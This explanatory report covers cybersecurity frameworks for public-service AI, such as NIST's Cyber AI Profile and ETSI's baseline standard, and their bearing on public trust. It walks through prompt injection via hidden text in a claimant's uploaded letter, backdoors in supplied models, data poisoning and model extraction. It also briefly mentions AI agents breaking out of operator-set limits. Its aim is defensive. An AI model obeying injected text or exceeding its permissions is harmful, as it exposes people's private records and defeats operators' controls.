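# Cybersecurity frameworks for AI and public trust in AI systems

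## How AI in a public service is built, attacked and trusted

A cybersecurity framework is a set of security outcomes or requirements that an organisation can follow, or that an assessor can check it against. Agencies and companies already use such frameworks for ordinary computer systems. Standards bodies are now extending them to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have started using AI to handle citizens' dealings with public services and because AI can fail in ways that older software does not. Many people also argue that the public will trust government AI only if it is secure. This claim needs different evidence from the claim that frameworks make AI secure.

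In Britain, GOV.UK Chat answers questions about official guidance inside the government's mobile app. More than 7,800 people used it in the weeks after a quiet release in March 2026, and benefits were among the topics in most demand, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In the United States, America.gov opened in September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, answers questions about benefits and eligibility, and accepts PDF uploads, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). For now it only gives information, but forms, applications and renewals are planned from 2027. Other public-service AI is not visible to the public. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a service that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and flags people who may need urgent help (DWP, *Whitemail Insights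 and Vulnerability Scanner*).

### A benefits assistant and its parts

A benefits agency might add an AI assistant to its website to answer claimants' questions, read letters they upload and look up their case records. GOV.UK Chat can't see users' personal information, but some people in its pilots wanted an adviser who could, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The same team is experimenting with AI that acts on a user's behalf.

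Suppose a claimant uploads her landlord's letter about a rent rise and asks whether her housing payment will change. The *model* writes the answer. Here it is a large language model, a program that has learned how to reply to text from an enormous body of text called the *training data*. The agency did not choose this data and usually cannot inspect it. GOV.UK Chat's builders are in much the same position. They use Anthropic's Claude and train no model of their own, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

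The AI system includes the model as well as the data, software, interfaces and infrastructure through which people use it. The agency's software places a *system prompt* before the claimant's question, with standing instructions to answer from official guidance, link to the page and give no personal advice. The software then searches a store of official pages and gives the model the passages closest in meaning to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and the passages are the *retrieved documents*. GOV.UK Chat's store starts from more than 700,000 pages, which a filter cuts to about 100,000 by removing the types of document likely to contain personal data. The model also receives the landlord's letter as more text.

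To find out what the claimant receives now, the model calls a *tool* that fetches her case record. A tool is a function that other software runs for the model. Tools make the assistant an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as searching, running code or changing records.

Guardrails are filters around the whole system that check what goes in and what comes out. GOV.UK Chat has two layers of guardrails, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). One blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and the other checks the answer before the user sees it. The service also rejects any question in which it detects a phone number, an email address or a card number. The benefits assistant could not simply copy that rule, because letters and case records consist largely of personal data.

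The assistant also keeps *logs* of questions, answers and tool calls, which staff can use to work out what went wrong. GOV.UK Chat stores its questions and answers for 12 months. At a benefits agency, logs kept that long would put a year of people's questions about rent, illness and debt in one database.

The last part is the *suppliers*. GOV.UK Chat depends on Anthropic for its model, Amazon for hosting and Google for data analysis. In *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, a Developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a System Operator deploys or maintains it. An agency that builds its own assistant around a supplier's model is both a Developer and a System Operator.

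### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort failures by what the victim loses. *Confidentiality* means only people with a right to information can see it. It fails if the look-up tool shows the claimant somebody else's case record. *Integrity* means data and systems stay as their rightful owners intended. It fails if someone alters a page in the document store and the assistant starts telling eligible people not to apply. *Availability* means people can use the service when they need it. It fails if the assistant goes down on the last day for renewing a claim.

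None of these needs a skilled attacker. A careless change by a member of staff could cause any of them, and heavy demand alone can make a service unavailable. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI helping to produce surges in demand on public services. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, though the people filing those claims were presumably not trying to attack the courts.

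Not every wrong answer is a security failure. GOV.UK Chat's latest accuracy score is 90%, and many of the misses answer only part of the question. If nobody has interfered with the system or its data, these are quality problems. A claimant who loses a month's money over a wrong answer may be unable to tell which kind of failure caused it, which makes it harder to measure how security failures affect trust.

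### Seven classes of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used vocabulary for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and what they can reach. It mostly uses "privacy" where other security specialists would use "confidentiality". For AI that generates text or images, it adds a further goal, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions set by the system's owner.

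*Data poisoning* is the planting of harmful examples in the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model performs badly or misbehaves in cases the attacker chooses. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users while it ran, less than 24 hours after launch. The benefits agency would run this risk if it trained a letter-sorting model on letters from the public.

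*Adversarial inputs* are images or texts that an attacker has altered so that the model misreads them. The change is often too slight for a person to notice, and the model itself is not modified. Researchers have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. An altered scan might likewise lead the assistant to misread a letter.

*Prompt injection* is probably the most serious of the seven for the benefits assistant. It happens when the model follows instructions in text that it should only read. Sometimes the user types this text, as in many jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. A third party can also hide it in a document, in which case the user is often the victim. For example, the landlord's letter could contain hidden text that makes the assistant disclose details from the claimant's record. This weakness is hard to fix because models take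 in instructions and data through the same channel.

GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts recorded in its pilots, but its testers warned that nobody can guarantee the same for every future attempt. The result is also little evidence about the security of AI systems that read letters from strangers, because GOV.UK Chat reads only typed questions and official pages.

In *model inversion*, an attacker analyses a model's outputs to infer sensitive information about its training data. The result usually resembles a typical member of a category in the data rather than an exact copy of anyone's record.

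*Membership inference* has the narrower aim of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Even that can be damaging. If the agency had trained a model on disability claims, a positive result would reveal that a named person had filed a claim.

In *model theft*, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, an attacker queries a model to learn its design or its parameters, the numbers set in training. Attackers apparently cannot make an exact copy, but they may be able to build an imitation that performs about as well. They can then use the imitation to prepare other attacks on the original.

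*Supply-chain compromise* reaches the agency through something it bought or borrowed, such as a model, a dataset or a plug-in. A ready-made model can contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Researchers have found that a backdoor can survive further training by the customer.

How much each attack matters depends on how the agency built its assistant. If the agency rents a model and never trains it on claimants' records, inversion and membership inference can't reveal those records from the model. But once the agency adds the look-up tool, prompt injection could expose the same records.

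### Controls, frameworks, standards, certificates and laws

A *control* is a single safeguard, such as a limit on who can open case records, a log of each look-up or a tested recovery plan. NIST keeps a catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and is now developing "overlays", selections from the catalogue adapted to particular kinds of AI, including assistants and agents. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but "Super Intelligence" here simply means AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to use that name for AI.

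A *framework* is a structured set of goals and safeguards that an organisation can work through, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both that framework and the overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

A *standard* states requirements precisely enough for somebody to check them. ETSI's document is a baseline standard, which means it sets a published minimum for every system in its scope. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, the benefits agency *shall* give the assistant only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, following the rule known as least privilege. The agency *should* use independent security testers, but it could meet every requirement without them.

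A *certificate* records an assessor's finding that a system or organisation met stated requirements at the time of the assessment. ETSI publishes separate guidance on how to assess AI systems against its standard. Certificates in this field can go out of date quickly. For instance, GOV.UK Chat's builders designed it to let them replace the model whenever a better one appeared, and a new model may have weaknesses that nobody tested for in the old one.

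A *law*, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds the agency whether or not the agency agrees with it. The word "shall" in a standard binds only organisations that have adopted it, unless a law or contract makes the standard compulsory for others.

None of these removes all the danger. Security specialists call the risk that remains after all the chosen controls are in place *residual risk*, and ETSI warns in the standard that AI systems will still carry a higher level of it.

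### Trust in the assistant, the agency and the government

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that reliance. Some philosophers think governments should aim to be trustworthy and let trust follow. A claimant may trust a chatbot, the agency that runs it and government in general to different degrees. She might count on the agency to pay her on time but refuse to upload a letter to its chatbot. Another claimant might distrust government in general but use the chatbot because it is quicker than the phone.

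In practice these attitudes are connected. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in Thailand in which trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government. Another study in the review found "trust transfer" between administrative processes, local government, political leaders and AI systems. Even so, one survey question about trust may not be enough to measure all these attitudes.

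People's trust in government can also differ from their trust in the AI it uses. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust in AI technology separately and cites research showing that people trust human officials more than machines on tax matters. Someone can therefore trust the tax office but distrust its software. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment that measured trust in government separately from people's sense of control and their demand for more government AI. Participants who learned about the benefits of AI in routine tasks trusted government somewhat more than those who read about purely human management. Even so, the paper concludes that such uses involve substantial trade-offs in public opinion. When participants instead learned about tensions in the use of AI, they trusted government less and felt less in control.

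The same care applies to security failures. If thieves copy the benefits agency's case records and a survey then finds lower trust in government, that result does not show that claimants trust the assistant any less.

### Five positions and three questions

There are five main views about how to secure AI in public services and make it worthy of trust:

1. AI is one more cybersecurity risk, and agencies should manage it with the methods they already use for other software.
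2. Every AI system in a public service should meet a common minimum standard.
3. Securing AI should be a legal duty, with consequences for those who neglect it.
4. Trust depends on ethics, including fairness and accountability, and security is only one part of that.
5. Agencies should not deploy AI in roles where nobody yet knows how to secure it.

A person can hold more than one of these views, such as wanting both a minimum standard and a law to enforce it. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives the reasoning behind the first view: many organisations already use SP 800-53 controls, and they can manage AI risks with methods similar to those for any other software.

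Much of the disagreement is over three questions of fact. One is whether frameworks prevent security failures. If they do, the case is stronger for managing AI through existing controls, setting a minimum standard and writing that standard into law. People who would hold back deployment doubt that frameworks prevent these failures, at least for attacks such as prompt injection.

Another question is whether security failures lower public trust. If they do not, or if they lower trust only in government at large, preserving trust in AI is a weak reason to spend money on security, although protecting claimants from harm would still be a strong one.

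It remains unclear whether visible security measures raise trust. The Government Digital Service evidently hopes they do, since its launch announcement introduced the list of safeguards with the words "We know trust matters". Those who put ethics first doubt that such measures will win over people who think the system treats them unfairly.

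## The case for managing AI as one more cybersecurity risk

A benefits agency that adds an AI assistant to its website already has a security programme, with rules about who can open case records, staff who watch for break-ins, contracts with suppliers and a plan for outages. People who see AI as one more cybersecurity risk think the agency should bring the assistant into that programme and change the programme only where AI makes a real difference.

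NIST has made this case in detail, starting from the fact that most of an AI system is ordinary software. The assistant's model is new, but it depends on databases, login pages and cloud servers that attackers have targeted for decades, and a thief with a caseworker's password doesn't need to trick the model. Controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software", according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for an online meeting in May. Some controls hardly change. For example, encrypting a model's weights (its parameters) is no different from encrypting other stored data, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a meeting in April.

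Existing programmes also have people and routines that would take years to rebuild. A separate programme for AI would need its own processes for choosing controls and checking whether they work, and it could leave gaps between the two programmes. For example, the AI team would probably build the assistant's look-up tool while the database team looked after the records.

Finally, organisations face different risks from AI. A chatbot that answers questions from public web pages can embarrass an agency, but an assistant that opens case records can expose claimants' illnesses and debts. Supporters of this approach would let each organisation spend its security budget according to what it stands to lose.

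According to NIST, many of the people it consulted also felt strongly, throughout the consultation, that it should build on what exists and not invent something new for AI. This is only moderate evidence that the approach is right, because people who already run security programmes have an interest in not starting again.

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) have also taken this approach to incidents in which AI agents break out of the limits their operators set, with no attacker involved. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices that build on NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and cite it throughout, though the agencies accept that such incidents also raise new problems.

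### The six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) in February 2024. It is voluntary, and organisations of any size can use it. It describes *outcomes* that an organisation should achieve, and each organisation chooses how to achieve them. The 106 specific outcomes, called subcategories, are grouped into 22 categories under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

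NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for its May meeting sorts proposed safeguards for AI agents under the six functions. Many of these safeguards would suit the benefits assistant.

*Govern* covers strategy, policy and responsibility. NIST suggests that organisations decide how much an agent may do alone and which actions need a person's approval. The benefits agency might decide that the assistant can explain payments but not change them.

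*Identify* means understanding what the organisation has and what could go wrong with it. The agency would list every tool the assistant can call, every supplier it depends on and every database it can reach, because staff can't restrict a tool they have forgotten about.

*Protect* covers safeguards, including access limits, encryption and staff training. To guard against prompt injection, NIST suggests treating all outside content as untrusted and placing a strict check before any tool call or sensitive action. In the benefits assistant, ordinary software would then allow or block the model's requests to open records, regardless of any instructions in the landlord's letter.

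*Detect* means finding and analyzing possible attacks. The agency would log the assistant's prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, and look for unusual patterns. If the assistant normally opens one record per conversation and suddenly opens forty, the agency should investigate.

*Respond* covers what the organisation does after it finds an incident. Staff might follow a prewritten plan for prompt injection, suspending the look-up tool and disabling the assistant's credentials.

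*Recover* means restoring what the incident damaged. NIST suggests testing that the fix worked before giving an agent its access back. Until then, claimants would need another way to get answers, such as a phone line.

Managers can use the same six headings to connect technology risks to the wider list of risks that an organisation's leaders review, as Witte (2026) does in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft from October. The head of the benefits agency could then weigh prompt injection against fraud or a budget shortfall, rather than having to leave it to a specialist AI committee.

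### The draft Cyber AI Profile

A *profile* applies the CSF to a particular setting. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), at NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, have drafted one for AI, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. NIST says more than 6,500 people had joined the project's mailing community by the time the draft came out. The draft is meant for users who already have a cybersecurity programme. It covers only cybersecurity, while NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework covers fairness and the other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

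The Profile has three focus areas. *Secure* covers protecting AI systems, their data, their suppliers and the other systems they rely on. *Defend* covers using AI for security work, such as finding the few alerts that matter among thousands. *Thwart* covers resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing fake emails, imitate a voice or automate several stages of a break-in.

The benefits agency would need all three. It would have to secure its assistant, it might use another AI system to spot suspicious look-ups, and it would have to train its staff to doubt a phone call that sounds exactly like their manager. Even an agency that used no AI would need to think about Thwart.

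Most of the Profile consists of tables, one for each function, with a row for each of the 106 subcategories. Each row lists the outcome from the CSF, considerations that apply to AI generally, advice for each focus area and a proposed priority. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which NIST says does not mean low. Where AI adds nothing new, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Each row also refers to other guidance, including relevant controls in SP 800-53.

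Here are two rows in simplified form, one from Protect and one from Respond:

| | PR.AA-05 (Protect) | RS.MA-01 (Respond) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The organisation sets, enforces and reviews access permissions, following least privilege and separation of duties | After declaring an incident, the organisation carries out its response plan together with relevant outside parties |
| AI generally | Give AI systems their own permissions, and give agents only what their role needs | Communicate with outside service and data providers |
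| Secure | Priority 1. AI systems may need new access policies because they can interact in unpredictable ways | Priority 2. Coordinate with AI suppliers, and consider whether a leak triggers a legal duty to notify people |
| Defend | Priority 2. Use AI to spot misuse of credentials, and review the privileges of defensive agents | Priority 2. Use AI to sort incidents and suggest how to contain them, and involve any outside providers that defensive AI relies on |
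| Thwart | Priority 1. Keep access controls strong against AI-enabled attempts to obtain credentials | Priority 2. Respond and coordinate faster, because AI-enabled attacks are fast and large |

To start with the Protect row, it would be a bad idea to give the assistant's look-up tool one account that can open every case record and rely on the system prompt to tell the model to open only the claimant's own. That is the easiest way to build the tool, but hidden text in the landlord's letter could make the model request somebody else's record, and the database would return it.

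The agency could achieve the outcome in this row by tying each look-up to the logged-in claimant, so that the database rejects requests for anyone else's record. The agency could also make the access read-only and end it when the conversation ends. *Separation of duties* means no single person or program controls every step of a sensitive task, so if the agency later let the assistant enter a new rent figure, a caseworker would have to approve the change.

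None of this stops prompt injection, but it limits what a successful attack can reach. The claimant's own record remains at risk because the assistant needs it to answer her question. The example still supports NIST's argument fairly well, because the best available remedy for this new attack is one that database administrators have used for decades.

Suppose an attack succeeds anyway. Staff notice that a dozen uploaded letters contained the same hidden instruction, and the assistant disclosed personal details in response. The agency can on its own suspend the look-up tool, but under the Respond row it would also bring in its suppliers. The model's supplier may know whether other customers have seen the same attack, and the hosting company may hold logs the agency needs. The agency's lawyers would have to check whether privacy law requires it to tell the claimants.

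All of this goes faster if the agency has prepared. Its contracts could name an emergency contact at each supplier and settle who keeps which logs, and for how long. If the agency waits until the day of the attack to negotiate access to logs, the supplier may have already deleted them.

### Control overlays

The Profile describes what to achieve, but an agency's engineers still have to decide what to build. NIST's planned Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) come closer to specifying that. An overlay can fill in blanks in the catalogue, change a control's wording or explain how the control applies.

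NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
- predictive AI, which estimates or classifies things from past data
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- the development of AI systems.

An organisation can combine overlays. The benefits assistant generates text and calls tools, so the agency would want the overlays for generative AI and single agents. If the agency also trained a model to sort incoming letters by urgency, it would need the predictive AI overlay as well.

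In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline of how its staff build an overlay. They start by matching each attack in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls that could reduce it. They assume that the organisation already applies the "moderate" baseline, a ready-made selection of controls from SP 800-53 for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. Then they adapt the controls to the specific use.

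The outline includes sample controls for predictive AI. One of them is RA-05, under which an organisation scans its systems for known weaknesses:

| | RA-05 in the SP 800-53 catalogue | RA-05 in the draft overlay |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | At a frequency the organisation chooses, or at random under a process it defines | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
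| What to cover | The system and the applications on it | Also the parts peculiar to AI, such as machine-learning libraries and model files |

Suppose the agency retrains its letter-sorting model every three months. If it had filled in the catalogue's blank with "once a year", three new versions of the model could go into service without a scheduled scan. Under the overlay's wording, each significant retraining would trigger a scan. This is an improvement, though the agency would still decide which changes count as significant and how often to scan between them.

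Other adaptations only add explanation. For example, the Profile's PR.AA-05 row refers to AC-06, the catalogue's control on least privilege. NIST's draft overlay adds that least privilege applies to services and AI agents as well as to people, and suggests giving each automated process its own identity. An agency could therefore start with an outcome in the Profile, follow the reference to a control and use the overlay to work out what that control means for AI.

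### The ISO management standards

Organisations outside the United States often build their security programmes around ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that adopts it must assess its risks, choose controls, record why it chose them, audit itself and keep improving. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets up a similar cycle for AI and covers more than security, including the effects of an AI system on people. The two standards share a structure, so an agency can run both through one set of policies, audits and management reviews. NIST's approach likewise adds AI to a management system that already works.

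Unlike the CSF, both ISO standards contain requirements that an independent body can certify an agency as meeting. The certificate covers the agency's management system, so it is good evidence that the agency has a process for finding and treating risks, but weak evidence that a particular assistant will resist a malicious letter.

### Where the documents stand in December 2026

Much of NIST's AI guidance remains unfinished:

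| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Final since February 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) | Preliminary draft of 16 December 2025; comments closed on 30 January 2026 |
| Control overlays (planned as NIST IR 8605 and 8605A to 8605D) | Outline of the predictive AI overlay, January 2026; no full draft on the project page |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Published; current edition from 2022 |
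| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 |

In mid-November, the project page for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", and no newer draft has turned up since. NIST plans to release a full public draft and hold another workshop before the final version, so the Profile probably won't be finished soon.

The overlays are running late. According to its FAQ, NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the target for the first two volumes to the end of June 2026. On 2 December, the project page still had only the outline. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

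The order of publication is also awkward for public services. Guidance on predictive AI comes first and guidance on agents comes last, so an agency building a benefits assistant will wait longest for the advice it most needs. NIST has at least been preparing for the work on agents. It says its request for information about agent security drew more than 500 responses. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft update of its attack taxonomy that focuses on agents, with comments due by 18 December.

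According to NIST, the Profile's page now says "SI" and COSAiS became COSIS on 20 October because of September's executive order on the name "Super Intelligence". Documents issued before the order keep their old wording.

### How much security is enough?

The main weakness of this approach is that an organisation can follow it faithfully and still not know whether it has done enough. For example, two benefits agencies might both use the Profile. One limits its assistant to the record of the logged-in claimant. The other lets its assistant open every record in the region, because its managers have decided that the assistant's role requires this. Both agencies have a policy, enforce it and review it once a year. Each could say that it had achieved the outcome in PR.AA-05, and a claimant could not tell which agency was safer.

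In their draft, Megas and colleagues deliberately leave this judgement to each organisation, which sets its own priorities and decides how to achieve the outcomes. They describe their proposed priorities as subjective, based on expert opinion and observations in the field, and nobody has derived those priorities from data on which safeguards prevent the most harm.

The next draft may give even less direction. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the Profile, and some people found the priority scores confusing. NIST considered several fixes, including a fourth priority level, but said in April that it would prefer to drop the scores. Some commenters wanted more direction and proposed agreeing on minimum standards for areas including monitoring data, the privileges of AI agents and the tests a system must pass before it returns to service.

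AI security may also be less similar to ordinary security than this case suggests. Commenters told NIST that large language models bring risks, such as prompt attacks and the theft of model weights, that go beyond standard controls. Megas and colleagues concede part of this, writing that weaknesses in AI systems tend to be harder to predict, find and diagnose than those in other systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. An agency can usually patch a faulty database, but it may have no patch for a model that treats the text of a letter as an instruction.

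The Profile and the overlays both assume that an organisation already has a working cybersecurity programme. This is reasonable for a large national department, but a small town council that buys a chatbot may have two IT staff and no risk assessment to add AI to. It would have to build a basic programme first.

NIST has a good reply to the complaint about priorities. The Profile is for hospitals, shops and power companies as well as benefits agencies, and no single ranking of 106 outcomes would suit them all. An organisation that also uses a profile written for its own sector might find that the two rankings conflict. AI also changes so quickly that a fixed ranking may soon be out of date, as urgent priorities become routine practice.

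Supporters can add that the CSF was never meant to settle the question alone. The overlays are more specific, and assessors can check SP 800-53 controls using procedures NIST has already published. In the US federal government, a named senior official must also accept a system's residual risk before the system goes into use. That official can look at the actual assistant and records, which the writers of a general standard cannot do.

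Voluntary guidance can also gain force over time. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring suggested in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue after a breach. This may well happen, but a benchmark is only useful if people can tell who has fallen short of it, and a judge would find that harder to tell if NIST removed the priority scores.

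The reply seems right about rankings but much less convincing about minimum requirements. A hospital and a benefits agency should spend their security budgets differently, but they could still share some requirements. It is hard to think of any public service whose assistant should be able to open a stranger's file because an uploaded letter contained an instruction to do so, and a rule against that would not depend on the agency's sector, budget or tolerance for risk.

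## The case for a common minimum standard for AI security

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, requires anyone who builds or runs an AI system that connects to other systems to give it only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risks of granting them (provision 5.1.2-6). A hospital, a bank and a benefits agency running such systems would all have to do this before claiming to meet the standard.

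ETSI and the UK government think every AI system needs to meet a common minimum security standard. ETSI's standard takes almost all of its wording from the UK government's earlier *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which justifies a separate code partly by pointing to data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data for AI. A security team using an ordinary software checklist will look for unpatched databases but may not think to look for hidden text in a letter that the AI system reads.

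Supporters also argue that a common standard would help buyers. In *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, say that customers usually lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to judge the risks of the AI they use. They conclude that suppliers should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. With a common standard, a benefits agency choosing between three chatbot suppliers could hold all three to one list of requirements instead of writing its own questionnaire. In *A world first* (2026), the standards body ETSI also promises businesses lower compliance costs, though it gives no figures.

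This view is closer to NIST's than it sounds. The UK government tells readers to treat its AI code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software, and many of the provisions, such as keeping an inventory and an incident plan, would suit any computer system. ETSI has also mapped its requirements to NIST's draft profile for AI. The main disagreement is over whether each organisation should decide for itself how much security is enough or have to meet a common minimum.

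### From guidelines to a European Standard

The text began as advice in joint guidelines, which CISA (2023) announced in November 2023 with the endorsement of 23 organisations from 18 countries. The guidelines describe a well-run organisation in the second person, with sentences such as "You treat logs as sensitive data". If an AI component can trigger actions, "you apply appropriate restrictions" to those actions. The advice is sensible, but it would be hard to prove that an organisation had failed to follow it.

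The UK government turned the advice into a draft code and asked for comments between May and August 2024. It received 123 responses. The *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports that, of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard and 11% opposed it. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted binding rules immediately. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures show that the plan was acceptable to most people who chose to reply, but they don't show whether the provisions stop attacks.

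Respondents were less sure about the level of detail. Only 45% thought the draft gave enough detail to improve security, and 32% thought it did not. The UK government described the 45% as a majority, although it was less than half. It kept the code short because it "did not want to make it prescriptive", and put the extra detail in a separate implementation guide. It added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of old systems, but declined to add requirements on ethics or bias, which it considered outside the scope of a security code.

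When the final code came out on 31 January 2025, the UK government (2025) said it would submit the text to ETSI and later update the code to match the resulting standard. It had chosen ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April. Its 13 principles are divided into 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries and adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December 2025.

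### Who has to do what

The standard gives duties to Developers, System Operators and *Data Custodians*, who control data permissions and protect data integrity. At the benefits agency, the team in charge of case records would be a Data Custodian. The agency itself is both a Developer and a System Operator, and the company that supplies its model is another Developer. Claimants and caseworkers are *End-users*.

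Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only "should":

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | All three groups | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, System Operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, System Operators | 5 | 2 |
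| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, System Operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | All three groups | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, System Operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | All three groups | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
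| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, System Operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Mostly System Operators | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, System Operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, System Operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, System Operators | 2 | 0 |

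ETSI is strictest about the supply chain and most lenient about human oversight, testing and monitoring, which is a strange balance for a technology whose behaviour is hard to predict.

### Secure design

Before it builds anything, the benefits agency *shall* write down the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plans for reducing them. This may show that it doesn't need AI. If most claimants only want to know how a rent rise affects their payment, an ordinary online calculator might be enough, and it can't be manipulated by instructions hidden in a letter. The agency *shall* also train its staff in AI security according to their roles, so caseworkers and programmers would get different courses.

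The permissions rule binds the agency as both Developer and System Operator. Under NIST's outcome on access, the agency could let its assistant open every record in the region. ETSI's rule would require the agency to name a function that needs all those records and to produce a risk assessment. The agency might meet this requirement with a broad description, such as "comparing similar cases", but an assessor would still have a specific claim to challenge.

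Another provision is much harder to apply. Developers and System Operators *shall* ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If an assessor took this literally, an AI assistant that reads letters from strangers might never pass. Assessors will presumably accept a serious effort, but ETSI doesn't specify how much resistance is enough.

Under Provision 5.1.3-1, Developers and System Operators *shall* analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks. Their threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack and how, *should* include regular reviews and cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. ETSI mentions prompt injection in the standard's introduction but not in this provision, so an agency that checks only the named attacks could miss its biggest problem.

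The agency also has to update its analysis as the system changes. If it later lets claimants upload photographs, it *shall* address the new risks. As a Developer, it *shall* also manage risks from abilities the assistant doesn't need. For instance, a model that accepts audio gives attackers another way in, even if the agency only needs it to read text.

As System Operator, the agency *shall* apply controls to the risks it has identified, but it may take account of cost and its own "corporate risk tolerance". This gives the agency back much of the discretion that a common minimum is supposed to limit.

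When a threat has no fix, the Developer *shall* tell the System Operator, who *shall* tell End-users. For the benefits assistant, this would mean warning claimants that hidden text in a document can mislead the assistant. The warning *should* explain the possible effects and what people can do about them, such as checking an answer with a caseworker before acting on it.

ETSI's warning about higher residual risk in AI systems is in provision 5.1.3-4, under which Developers and System Operators *should* continuously monitor and review their infrastructure. The UK government announced that it had strengthened this to "shall", but both its published code and the European Standard use "should", so one of the main remedies for the residual risk is optional. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the launch announcement from ETSI (2026), in which Scott Cadzow, chair of the committee responsible,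 said organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

Developers and System Operators *should* build in ways for people to oversee the system, and Developers *should* make its outputs easy to assess. The only requirement is that an organisation relying on human oversight to reduce a risk *shall* build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, if the agency relied on a caseworker to approve new rent figures, the software would have to block any change without that approval. Showing the original letter beside the proposed figure would also help. The requirement would not apply if the agency had never listed oversight as a safeguard. The UK government had rewritten the principle after some respondents misunderstood its purpose and others complained about the burden.

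### Secure development

All three groups *shall* keep a full inventory of their assets and the connections between them. For the assistant, this would include the model version, the system prompt, the document store, the look-up tool, the logs and every account the software uses. System Operators *shall* adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and they *should* be able to restore the system to a known good state. If an attacker altered a page in the document store, for example, the agency would need a copy from before the change. The UK government originally made the ability to restore the system a requirement, but changed it to a recommendation after consultation.

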